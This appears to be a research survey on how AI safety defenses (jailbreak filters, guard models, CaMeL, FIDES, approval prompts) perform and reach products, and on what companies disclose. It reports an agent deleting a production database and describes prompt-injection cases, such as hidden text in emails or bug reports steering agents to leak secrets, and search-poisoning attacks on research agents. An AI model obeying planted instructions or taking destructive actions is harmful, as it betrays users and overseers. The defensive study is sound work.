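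The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells guardrails and included its own in the test. Its commercial guardrail took about 0.05 seconds and scored a perfect 1.0 on a set of long prompts that the company had put together. The differences in results between instructions are more trustworthy, since Enkrypt had less to gain from them.

Their results also show why a buyer needs separate scores for attacks and harmless prompts. Microsoft's Azure filter scored 1.0 on a set of harmless prompts that look harmful but only 0.01 on one set of attacks, so it was allowing nearly everything in both. Amazon's Bedrock filter scored 0.99 on a set of advanced jailbreaks but 0.11 on a collection of popular, harmless role-play prompts, most of which it must have flagged.

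Many filters have an adjustable threshold for blocking requests. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) describes a guard model that calculates the probability that a text is unsafe and lets each customer choose the threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests, so changing it reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The paper reports a 95th-percentile delay of 0.27 seconds. Its accuracy figures are F1 scores from the developers' tests of their own product, and a customer can't calculate a false positive rate from those scores.

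SelfDefend shows how much less useful a strict defense can make a model. Of the 11 defenses that Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested, it was the best at preventing answers to plainly worded harmful requests, cutting the share answered by Mistral-7B from 28 to 1 percent. With Gemma-2-9B, however, it led to outright refusals of more than half of the safe XSTest prompts. It also substantially reduced accuracy on exam questions in fields such as health and law.

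A defense's false positive rate also depends on how a team configures it. Wang, Ji and colleagues compared defenses on OR-Bench and found that filters for improbable text had the lowest rate. They had set the threshold so high that no plainly worded harmful prompt in their test set would exceed it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that such a filter refused a very high share of ordinary user requests, although it barely affected scores on exam questions. Different thresholds could explain much of the disagreement.

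Adding more defenses can bring diminishing returns. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* reports that, on a Qwen model, a safety reminder in the prompt lowered the attack success rate by 11.7 points for each percentage point of extra false refusals. Marking untrusted text lowered it by 6.3 points, and the full layered defense by only 2.9. The full defense raised false refusals on XSTest from 9.6 to 19.6 percent on Qwen and from 8.0 to 25.6 percent on Llama.

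False positives can be especially disruptive for agents, because one mistake can stop a long task. If an agent reads 20 harmless documents per task and a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of such documents, about 18 percent of tasks will have at least one false alarm. *The Price of Safety* cites a result from AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection in agents, where a detector's false positives reduced the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o completed from 69.0 to 41.5 percent.

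### When a high cost is acceptable

A filter with low precision can still be worth using. In the example with a 1 percent false positive rate, the service blocks about 105 harmless requests for every harmful one. Leaving aside the cost of running the filter, blocking is worthwhile if one harmful answer does more than 105 times as much damage as one wrongful refusal. An insulting joke probably doesn't do that much damage, but useful help with a biological weapon clearly would. If only 1 request in 10 million sought such help, the ratio would rise to about 105,000 to one, and a company could still reasonably accept it. This calculation assumes that the attacker doesn't keep trying until something gets through.

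Running the filter on fewer requests also reduces how much computing it needs and how many harmless requests it blocks. Suppose that all 1,000 harmful requests concern one subject, which accounts for 1 percent of the traffic, and that the service can recognize that subject with little computing. The filter then examines 100,000 requests instead of 10 million. It still blocks 950 harmful requests, but only 990 harmless ones.

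Few people would wait 28 seconds for a safety check before every chat message, but the same delay before an agent makes a large payment might be trivial. A defense's overhead can fall as engineers improve the method, as happened with Anthropic's classifiers.

A narrow filter's mistakes fall mostly on people who work in the field it covers. The 990 harmless requests in the example might come largely from biologists or doctors, and a refusal could harm them much more than it would harm an average user. A company that treats every wrongful refusal as equally minor would underestimate that harm.

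## How research settings differ from products

A defense that needs little compute and is hard to break still has to fit a product. Researchers usually test defenses on a model they can download, using tasks they chose themselves, with no customers who might object. A company often rents its model from another company, and its users ask for things that no engineer listed in advance. The clearest evidence of this mismatch concerns agents.

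### What agent products use

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveys agent security up to April 2026, covering 59 papers, 21 agent systems in production use and 26 security plugins. It sorts safeguards that involve a person into five categories. A safeguard counts even if the person only writes the request that a program checks the agent's actions against. The examples in the table concern a coding agent whose user has asked it to fix a bug that a stranger reported on a public website.

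| Category | Example | Papers | Production systems | Plugins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope limits | The agent can open files in the project's folder and nowhere else | 4 | 16 | 6 |
| Runtime approval | The agent asks the user before it runs a command | 5 | 15 | 4 |
| Written policies | A rules file forbids the agent to change the payment code | 13 | 14 | 8 |
| Trust labeling | The system marks the stranger's report as untrusted and won't let it influence sensitive actions | 8 | 0 | 0 |
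| Intent anchoring | A checker compares each action with the request to fix the bug, and stops the agent from emailing a password file | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Wang, Li and Tian argue that companies chose scope limits, approvals and policies because they learned from experience that people are more reliable than automated judgments of what a user wants. A request like "fix this bug" is too vague to help a checker decide unclear cases. An attacker who can fool the agent may also be able to fool the model that checks it.

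The fact that no product uses trust labeling or intent anchoring is weak support for this argument because so few papers cover them. If products adopted 1 in 20 agent defenses of any kind (an invented figure), there would be about an even chance that they adopted none from the 13 papers in these two categories, since 0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51. Written policies, which 14 systems use, are the subject of just as many papers, although the paper's abstract describes trust labeling and intent anchoring as the most heavily studied categories.

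The study excludes purely automated defenses, such as filters and training against prompt injection, so it can't show that companies prefer human judgment to automation in general.

Some safeguards may also be invisible to outsiders. Wang, Li and Tian relied on public documentation, engineering blogs and system cards, and they acknowledge that companies may have undisclosed mechanisms. They could easily have missed a check that runs on a company's servers. Their definition also excludes the data labels inside Salesforce's agent platform because users can't see them.

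Written policies are widely adopted, but products and papers often implement them differently. In five of the 14 production cases, the policy is plain text that the model is supposed to obey, so a prompt injection can override it. None of the 13 papers proposes this design, and about half of them use a separate program that enforces the rules whatever the model does.

### Popular safeguards that work badly

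Widespread use doesn't show that a safeguard works, and Wang, Li and Tian describe problems with the popular ones. A single coding task can trigger dozens of approval prompts, and people who see that many stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Many products offer an "always allow" button, but each click permanently widens what the agent may do. The researchers blame overly broad scope limits for a July 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a production database.

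Anthropic has since measured approval fatigue in its coding agent, Claude Code. Users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But when Anthropic showed testers dangerous commands, the testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 (13.6 percent), according to the developer site Hyrax. They blocked about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier Anthropic was replacing the prompts with stopped 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the gap is very large.

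### Whether the zeros still hold

The count of zero for trust labeling was out of date within weeks. On May 20, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced trust labels for the company's Agent Framework, one of the 21 systems. The feature, called FIDES, is based on a research paper by Costa and colleagues.

In Microsoft's example, an agent reads a bug report containing a hidden instruction to post a file of secrets as a public comment. FIDES labels the report untrusted and the file private. The agent may still open the file, but the framework then blocks it from posting anything in public, whether or not the model detects the attack.

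FIDES is experimental, and developers have to turn it on. They also have to label each data source, because the framework treats unlabeled material as trusted. Once an agent has read something untrusted, the rest of its run normally counts as untrusted too, which could block harmless actions.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, has added similar labels to its Copilot CLI, another of the 21 systems. According to Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, the labels are behind an experimental setting and don't yet cover every tool. Two of the 21 systems therefore offer trust labeling, but an option that is off by default shows only that the feature is available. Microsoft is also deploying its own research, so the case is weak evidence about whether products adopt methods from outsiders.

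Wang, Li and Tian suspected that ordinary users don't think of data sources as more or less trustworthy. GitHub's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a system that avoids this problem by using judgments people already make. A software project's maintainer can restrict an agent to material from the project's members, or approve a stranger's comment with a thumbs-up. The system doesn't yet stop an agent from leaking one project's data into another.

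The study's count of zero for intent anchoring partly reflected which products the researchers examined. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, described such a check four months before the study's cutoff for Google's browser, which is not among the systems the study names. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, examines each action the agent proposes and vetoes any that don't serve the user's stated goal.

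Two products in the sample now have something close to intent anchoring. Claude Code's classifier, which became the default on several plans in August 2026, decides which actions can go ahead without a prompt. It evidently takes the user's intent into account, since Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow risky actions when that intent is ambiguous. OpenAI says that a second agent in Codex can approve low-risk actions, or riskier ones that the user has sufficiently authorized. Wang, Li and Tian had found no production system that fully adopted this kind of risk-based approval.

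Chrome's agent is designed to ask users before it completes a purchase or sends a message, and Codex still stops to ask them about riskier actions. But since April, automated checks have taken over many routine decisions from users.

### CaMeL and one email

CaMeL, one of the eight trust-labeling designs in the study, shows in detail what stands between a research design and a product. Google DeepMind published it in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a simple task. A user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

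1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request, but not the email, and writes a short program: get the last email, extract Bob's address, send the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
4. The interpreter records that the address came from an untrusted source.
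5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy. If the user already trusts the address, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the assistant asks the user.

If the email contained a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the instruction couldn't add a forwarding step to the program, because the privileged model never receives it. It could still cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. An earlier design by Willison had the two models but no policy check, so it would have sent the reminder to the attacker. CaMeL would detect that the address is unfamiliar and prompt the user for approval.

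CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add steps to the plan, and its policies, which are essential, limit where data can go. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* reports tests on AgentDojo, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) repeated such tests with newer models. With the policies off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. With them on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

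CaMeL's guarantee does not cover every harm. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out that an assistant could repeat a planted instruction in a summary, and the reader might follow it.

### What CaMeL costs and what a product would have to change

Estimates of how many tasks CaMeL can complete vary widely. Wang, Li and Tian report that it completed 77 percent of the tasks in its evaluation with its guarantee in place. Tallam and Miller give 67 percent, probably from an earlier version of the paper. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its task performance as comparable to other agents'. *AgentSys* (2026), which proposes a rival design, tested CaMeL on AgentDojo and found that no attacks succeeded but that CaMeL completed only 30 percent of ordinary tasks.

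Part of the gap may come from how testers set CaMeL up. An ordinary agent reads a tool's result before deciding what to do with it, but CaMeL writes its program before seeing any results, so it needs each result's format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) notes that AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions lack this information and that the original CaMeL evaluation had to add it. A test without it would make CaMeL look much worse. The choice of model could also explain some of the gap.

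CaMeL is also slow. On 200 AgentDojo cases, *ToolFence* (2026), another rival design, measured an average of 81.7 seconds with CaMeL and 6.3 seconds without a defense. People might accept that delay for a background task, but probably not in a chat.

A company that wanted to use CaMeL would have to describe every tool's output in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls this a modest, one-time job for a given set of tools. The job would be harder for a product whose users can connect new tools at any time.

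The company would also need a policy for each tool and someone to maintain them. The CaMeL paper lists this as a limitation. Tallam and Miller expect organizations with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. If users have to write the policies, many will get them wrong. Even Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, has trouble thinking them through. Whenever a policy can't settle a case, the assistant asks the user, which brings back approval fatigue.

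The most serious obstacle is that many useful tasks can't be planned in advance. An agent can't decide how to fix a bug until it has read the code. Researchers who work on designs that require advance planning openly accept this limit. For example, the patterns described in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

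Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder planning becomes when an agent controls a computer by looking at the screen and clicking (*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*). In AgentDojo, CaMeL's programs averaged about 5 tool calls and 4 branches, or points where the program chooses between alternatives. Computer tasks needed about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, because the planner couldn't see the screen and had to allow for any cookie banner or failed click that might occur.

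This version of CaMeL kept at most 57 percent of the performance of the strongest models. The researchers also left out the policies, because a click at a given spot on the screen has no fixed meaning for a rule to refer to. An attacker still couldn't add steps to the plan, but could disguise an advertisement as a cookie banner and get the agent to click it.

Parker writes that CaMeL and Willison's earlier design partly inspired Chrome's User Alignment Critic, which *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) describes as part of Chrome's "auto browse" feature. The critic sees a description of each proposed action but no web content, so text on a malicious page can't reach it directly. However, Chrome's main planning model does read web pages and adjusts its plan as it goes. The critic is also a model that can misjudge an action, whereas CaMeL's interpreter applies fixed rules. Google kept the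 idea of shielding one component from untrusted text but gave up CaMeL's guarantee. This tradeoff lets Chrome's agent do tasks that nobody could plan in advance.

This influence would not appear in a count of products that run CaMeL. It also passed between two parts of Google, and an outside group would find such a transfer harder to achieve.

### Test models, access and new releases

Researchers often test defenses on small models, since these take little compute to run and anyone can download them. The comparisons of jailbreak defenses by Wang, Ji and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. But a defense can have the opposite effect on small models from its effect on stronger ones. Foerster and colleagues report that one version of the CaMeL defense reduced the strongest models' performance on computer tasks by at least 43 percent but improved the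 performance of smaller open models by up to 19 percent. A team that tested only small models could have concluded that the added security did not reduce performance.

Many defenses also require access that a product's developer doesn't have. Most businesses use closed models that they can't retrain, according to Tallam and Miller. These businesses can't use training methods such as SecAlign, which teaches a model to ignore injected instructions, unless the model's owner applies them. They also can't use most activation probes. Nor can they use Hidden State Guard and circuit breakers, which stopped the most attacks on Mistral-7B in tests by Xu and colleagues. CaMeL avoids this problem because it works with any model that can write a suitable program.

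A new model release can undo the work of fitting a defense to a product. An activation probe learns patterns in one model's activations, so its developers must retrain it for the next model. Defenses outside the model need less work, but they still need testing. A filter that is itself a general-purpose model can behave differently after its provider updates it. The hate speech detector that Evertz and colleagues rebuilt caught half as many hateful posts with one GPT-4 snapshot as with another.

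CaMeL involves no training, but even it depends on instructions that suit the planning model. Foerster and colleagues wrote their instructions after studying which plans had succeeded, and describe the engineering effort as comparable to building an ordinary computer-use agent. A company can retune its defenses before it releases a model, but academic researchers usually have to wait for the release. By the time they publish, the company may have moved on to another model.

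### Short tests and simulated websites

Many jailbreak tests consist of one request and one answer, but real conversations can last for hours. This gives attackers time for multi-turn attacks like the one that got past nearly every guardrail in the comparison by Wang, Ji and colleagues.

The gap is wider still for deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. Such an agent may run tens or hundreds of searches for one report, and what it reads affects what it searches for next. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, reviewed 34 studies of the security of these agents and of related search systems:

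| Where the researchers ran their tests | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated or offline collections of pages | 19 | 55.9% |
| The real web | 11 | 32.4% |
| Real search results with planted material added | 4 | 11.8% |

None of the 34 studies planted misleading pages and followed their effect through to the final report of a commercial product. Most of the studies are about attacks, but those that tested defenses used simulated or offline pages at a similar rate. The review coded 14 studies as testing at least one defense, and eight of those as using such pages.

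Simulating the web avoids the risk of misleading people with planted false information, and it lets researchers repeat a test exactly, which they can't do on the real web once pages have changed. But the result depends on how the simulation ranks pages and how many it contains, so a defense that works in simulation may not work with a commercial search engine.

Testing one search at a time can also hide how an attack spreads. One type of defense limits the influence of a few poisoned pages by having the model answer from each search result separately, then combining the answers. Luo and colleagues point out that this limit is guaranteed for only a single round of searching. If a poisoned page in the first round changes the agent's next question, all the later results may be about the wrong thing. Only nine of the 34 studies looked at the planning stage, where this happens.

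CaMeL and FIDES can stop a research agent from sending a report to a stranger, but they don't solve this problem. The agent is useful because it changes its plan in response to what it reads, so fixing the plan in advance would remove most of its value.

Luo and colleagues demonstrated the weakness with an attack that contains no instructions. The attacker only publishes pages promoting an invented measure for comparing products, on which the attacker's product does well. Across 3,520 runs, the attack made that product the top recommendation in 16 to 28 percent of reports. Prompt injection detectors failed against it because there was no injected instruction to detect.

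Another defense, which keeps the agent's searches close to the user's original question, also failed. In an earlier test of only ten questions, it had cut the share of successful attacks from 38.5 to 18.3 percent. The researchers' own defense, which marks where each piece of information came from, did not lower the quality of the reports, but an attacker could get around it by planting the invented measure on several sites. The researchers ran all of these experiments in an offline sandbox, so success rates on the live web could be quite different.

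## What AI companies cite and what they keep private

A company may test a defense that fits its product and then reject it, or adopt it without telling anyone. To learn which published defenses are in use, outsiders have to rely on what companies choose to publish, and much of that evidence is weaker than it looks.

### Ranking the evidence of adoption

The table ranks five kinds of public evidence, starting with the strongest.

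| Evidence | What it supports | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The company states that it runs the method in a product | Deployment at the time of the statement | The feature may be optional or experimental, and the statement can go out of date |
| A system card names the method | The company used the method somewhere in its work on that model | The company may have used it only for testing |
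| A company paper cites the method | Someone at the company knew of it | The paper may cite it as background, as a rival or as a failure |
| An author of the method joins the company | The company could learn the method first-hand | The author may work on something else there |
| A product's safeguard resembles the method | The general idea is useful in a product | The company's engineers may have thought of it themselves |

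Microsoft's announcement of FIDES belongs in the first row because Microsoft named both the research behind the feature and the product that offers it, but the announcement doesn't show how many developers have turned the feature on. Google's statement that CaMeL partly inspired a safeguard in Chrome is harder to place, because the published idea influenced the product but Chrome doesn't run CaMeL.

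A system card that mentions a published filter is weaker evidence that the developer uses it on live requests than a direct statement would be, because system cards cover testing as well as safeguards. The developer might have used the filter only to score the model's answers before release.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) reports that academic experts constantly move to company laboratories and back, although the two groups write few papers together. A single hire is weak evidence that a company has adopted the researcher's published method, since it may have hired them for general skill. But if the company's next product also has a safeguard much like that method, the two facts together make adoption a likely explanation.

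### What citations and silence show

A citation can be evidence that a company uses a defense and still leave use very unlikely. In an invented example, researchers have published 500 defenses and a company runs two of them. The company's papers cite those two and 58 others. A citation then raises the chance that the company uses a given defense from 0.4 percent (2 in 500) to 3.3 percent (2 in 60). Some citations are evidence against use. Nasr and colleagues cited 12 defenses because they had attacked them, mostly successfully.

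Silence is also hard to interpret. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a company uses a certain defense, and then finds no public mention of it. How far that estimate should fall depends on how often the company names the outside methods it uses:

chance of use after silence = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Here p is the original estimate and d is the share of the outside methods in use that the company names publicly. An estimate of 10 percent falls only to 7.7 percent if the company names a quarter of them, but to 1.1 percent if it names nine in ten.

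Outsiders don't know d for any company, but it is probably low, since Zhang argues that companies have little incentive to describe their protections, and the terms they use are often broad. The summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists "model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards, and monitoring", which could describe most of the defenses in the literature. In the same month, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced that Fable, the generally available model, has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. This confirms that safeguards are running in a product, but readers can't tell whether any of them began as someone else's paper.

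### Company and university papers

Strauss and colleagues compared what companies and universities publish. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, of which 1,178 were about safety and reliability. Each paper had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six US universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington).

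Before adjusting for authorship, the universities had 795 of the safety and reliability papers and the companies had 383. The researchers then gave each institution credit in proportion to its share of a paper's authors. A paper with four authors, two of them from OpenAI, counts as half a paper for OpenAI, which also gets half the citations. The table uses these adjusted figures.

| | Six universities | Five companies |
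|---|---|---|
| Generative AI papers | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Citations | 78,858 | 119,845 |
| Citations per paper | 22 | 78 |
| Share of papers about safety and reliability | About 1 in 8 | About 1 in 6 |

The companies published fewer than half as many papers as the universities but received about 50 percent more citations. Google DeepMind alone had more citations than the top four universities combined. In safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities.

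Differences in subject don't seem to explain the gap. After accounting for topic, Strauss and colleagues estimated that a company paper had up to a 9 percent chance of being among the 1 percent most cited, compared with at most about 2 percent for a university paper. The true gap may be larger, because the data seem to omit about 13,000 citations of an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions. Adding them would increase OpenAI's total of 17,709 by nearly three-quarters. The researchers also didn't collect papers from Meta's website.

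The study is less informative about defenses. A language model used titles and abstracts to sort the safety and reliability papers into eight categories, none of which is for defenses. A jailbreak filter could fall under "privacy and security", and a safety training method would probably count as "alignment". The citation gap for defenses alone could be wider or narrower.

The citation counts by Strauss and colleagues are also a poor measure of adoption because they track how often other papers cite company research. Counting the university papers that company researchers cite would better indicate whose defenses companies use, though it would still have all the weaknesses of citations as evidence.

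The researchers counted only four papers on moderation and filtering in the collection. That is surprisingly few, since Wang, Ji and colleagues found 45 guardrails against jailbreaks alone. Many of those 45 may have come from other institutions or appeared after March 2025, and the researchers may have defined the category narrowly. If the count is roughly right, though, leading companies and universities have published very little about a kind of safeguard that companies widely deploy, and researchers elsewhere who design filters have few published accounts of what a large service needs from one.

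### What system cards name

System cards are closer to products than research papers are, but Strauss and colleagues left them out of their data. References in these cards need careful reading. For example, in the executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the passage on cybersecurity names four tests (ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym) but refers to the safeguards only as "our classifiers". The summary also credits METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, with external testing. OpenAI names METR's time horizon evaluation among the outside assessments of GPT-5.

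Companies have more reason to name the tests they use than the defenses. Readers can't interpret a score without knowing which test produced it, and a high score on a respected test is good publicity. Naming the source of a filter brings little benefit and might help attackers. A count of every outside method named in system cards would therefore mostly measure benchmark use. A count of only the defenses would probably underestimate their use, because companies can use a defense without naming it.

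A useful count would have to record whether the company ran each method on users' requests, used it only in testing, or just mentioned it. It should also list the company's own inventions separately.

A card can help defense researchers even if it names no published defenses. Anthropic explains that it set a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model had become more capable at cybersecurity, so the classifiers would continue to block some harmless uses. According to Anthropic, they produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Someone designing a filter can infer that Anthropic will tolerate some false positives in a dangerous field and is working to reduce them.

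### Why companies keep defenses private

One reason companies give for keeping safety work private is that publishing it could help attackers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites this risk to explain why the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work. The concern is reasonable for a filter's weights, because anyone who had them could search for a way past the filter on a private computer. An automated search on the company's own service needs so many queries that the company might notice it.

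This argument is a much weaker reason to hide which method a product uses. A defense that has passed a good adaptive evaluation has held up against testers who knew how it worked. A company could name the paper behind a filter and still withhold the weights, the blocking threshold and the training examples.

Competition is another reason for keeping safety work private. Anthropic describes some safety information as commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. Safeguards can be hard to separate from such details. For instance, explaining an activation probe might reveal something about the design of the model it reads.

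There is some evidence that companies have become more secretive about research in general. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and cite a news report that the company may be deliberately publishing less to protect its lead. They add that DeepMind was also changing from a pure research laboratory to one that makes a product, Gemini. Publications also fell noticeably at Microsoft and three of the universities, so secrecy at one company can't explain the whole decline.

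Strauss and colleagues also blame the fear of lawsuits. Companies' detailed logs of how their products behave can contain evidence of bias, privacy leaks or manipulation. A filter's logs could pose a similar legal risk, because a list of the harmful requests it missed might help someone suing the company. This explanation is plausible but poorly documented for defenses. The lawsuits the researchers mention concern matters such as the use of copyrighted work and chatbots that allegedly encouraged self-harm. None involves a company that withheld a defense on legal advice.

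According to Strauss and colleagues, academics who work with AI companies typically get tightly restricted access and need the company's permission to publish. A university team could therefore help test a defense on real traffic and be unable to report the result. If companies refuse permission more often when a result is embarrassing, the published results of these partnerships will look better than all their results taken together.

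### The case for openness

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, an essay about the risk that people lose control of AI systems, Cotra (2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on judgments that outsiders can't examine. Researchers have no settled way to measure that risk, and companies don't make standardized claims about it that an auditor could confirm or refute. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may only have taught their models to do well on those tests. Cotra therefore worries that plans for auditing are more advanced than the science.

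Part of this argument applies to defenses. An auditor can check whether a filter meets a required false positive rate, but someone first has to decide what rate is acceptable and which requests to measure it on. Those decisions will be better if many researchers can see how filters perform on real traffic. But measuring a filter is easier than measuring the risk of losing control, so auditors of filters need less public evidence to do useful work.

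Strauss and colleagues propose graded access to company data. Companies with high-risk products would supply three kinds of data: logs altered to protect users' privacy, records of how the system handled requests, and a list of facts about each model, such as its version, training methods and known limitations. Approved academics would get limited samples. Accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. The law would protect companies from some of the liability that sharing might create.

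With the logs, defense researchers could, for example, calculate a filter's precision from the real share of harmful requests instead of an assumed one. If the list of facts about each model also named its safeguards and the published work behind them, outsiders could look up which defenses companies had adopted.

The researchers compare their proposal to the rules that make banks report suspicious transactions. Banks can't be sued for filing these reports in good faith. But the same rules forbid anyone to disclose that a report exists, so the comparison supports giving information to regulators better than it supports public research.

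### What outside assessors can publish

Some companies have begun to let outside assessors see private information and publish conclusions about it. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto them. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced its own assessments with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

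Outside reviewers can't always publish the evidence behind their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the confidential details could help competitors develop AI faster. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

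Two of OpenAI's assessors have published their terms in some detail. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions of a six-week project, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's terms.

| Assessor and company | What may stay out of the public report | What the assessor may disclose about the limits |
|---|---|---|
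| METR at Anthropic | Any non-public information that Anthropic redacts | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended significantly on it |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information, at OpenAI's request, and all results on internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and whether its restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |
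| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, at OpenAI's request, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable | How redactions affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

Without the right to describe these limits, a report with little evidence would be indistinguishable to readers from one whose evidence the company had removed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls OpenAI's agreement to this right an essential part of the project. Transluce has editorial control over its report and can take disputes about redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee will also receive the complete findings, including those the public can't see.

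Goodfire will publish some of what it learns from analyzing the inner workings of OpenAI's models, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

Publication may also come late. OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay is sensible when a report describes a way past a safeguard, since attackers could use it immediately. But the safeguard in the product may have changed by the time the report is published.

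None of these assessments is meant to trace the origins of a company's defenses, and the terms would make that difficult. The company may ask to remove non-public information, which could include the name of a method used in a product. An engineer's memory may often be the only record that an idea came from a particular paper. If an OpenAI engineer told Apollo Research that a filter was based on a university group's method, Apollo could publish that only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions.

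## Filters and probes that reached deployment

Companies keep much of their safety work private, but some have described particular filters and probes in detail and said they run them on real requests. In most of these cases, the company had developed the defense itself. Ideas from outside also contributed, especially to activation probes, but company engineers had to do a lot more work to make those ideas suitable for a product.

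### Guard models that anyone can download

Meta released the trained weights of its guard model, Llama Guard, in December 2023. The project had more support than most research papers get. The acknowledgments in *Llama Guard* (2023) list several executive sponsors and colleagues who helped with product, legal, policy, marketing and privacy work.

Llama Guard is a language model that reads a user's prompt, alone or with the reply, and writes whether the text is safe or unsafe. If the text is unsafe, it also lists the policy categories that the text violates. Mozilla.ai, which includes the model in a library of guardrails, explains in its documentation for *Llama Guard* that the model evaluates a reply in the context of the prompt. Context matters because "mix them in equal parts" could be about paint or explosives. A later version, Llama Guard 4, has 12 billion parameters and can also check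 images, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard lets each developer write the policy. One example in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* is a video game forum that wants to find posts about cheating. Mozilla.ai's documentation for *gpt-oss-safeguard* shows how a written policy becomes a label. For the forum, the steps would be:

1. The forum's staff write down what counts as discussing cheating.
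2. The library makes this policy the guard model's system prompt and adds an instruction to end with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE".
3. The model reads a post, reasons about whether it breaks the policy, and gives its verdict.
4. The library converts the verdict into a yes or no, and the forum's own software decides whether to hide the post or alert a moderator.

Staff can change a rule for gpt-oss-safeguard by editing the policy, whereas an ordinary classifier would need new labeled examples and more training. But OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* warns that the model can be slow and use a lot of computing power, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

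OpenAI first developed this approach for its own use and later released a version to the public, the reverse of turning a published paper into a product. The larger public model scored about the same as OpenAI's internal one on the company's moderation test (F1 scores of 82.9 and 82.8 percent) and slightly lower on ToxicChat, a public test (79.3 and 81.3 percent).

Google and Alibaba also have guard models, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard. Google built ShieldGemma on its open-weight Gemma 2 models and used synthetic data to make the training examples more varied. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that ShieldGemma beat Llama Guard by 10.8 percent on public benchmarks.

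All these models work on text rather than activations, so even a company that rents its main model can use them. Licenses also make adoption easier. NVIDIA lists Llama Guard 4 as ready for commercial use, and OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard under the permissive Apache 2.0 license.

### What download figures show

In August 2026, the Hugging Face page for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* showed 5,595 downloads in the previous month. The page for the smaller *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* on LM Studio, where people get models to run on their own computers, lists about 8,200 downloads from that platform alone.

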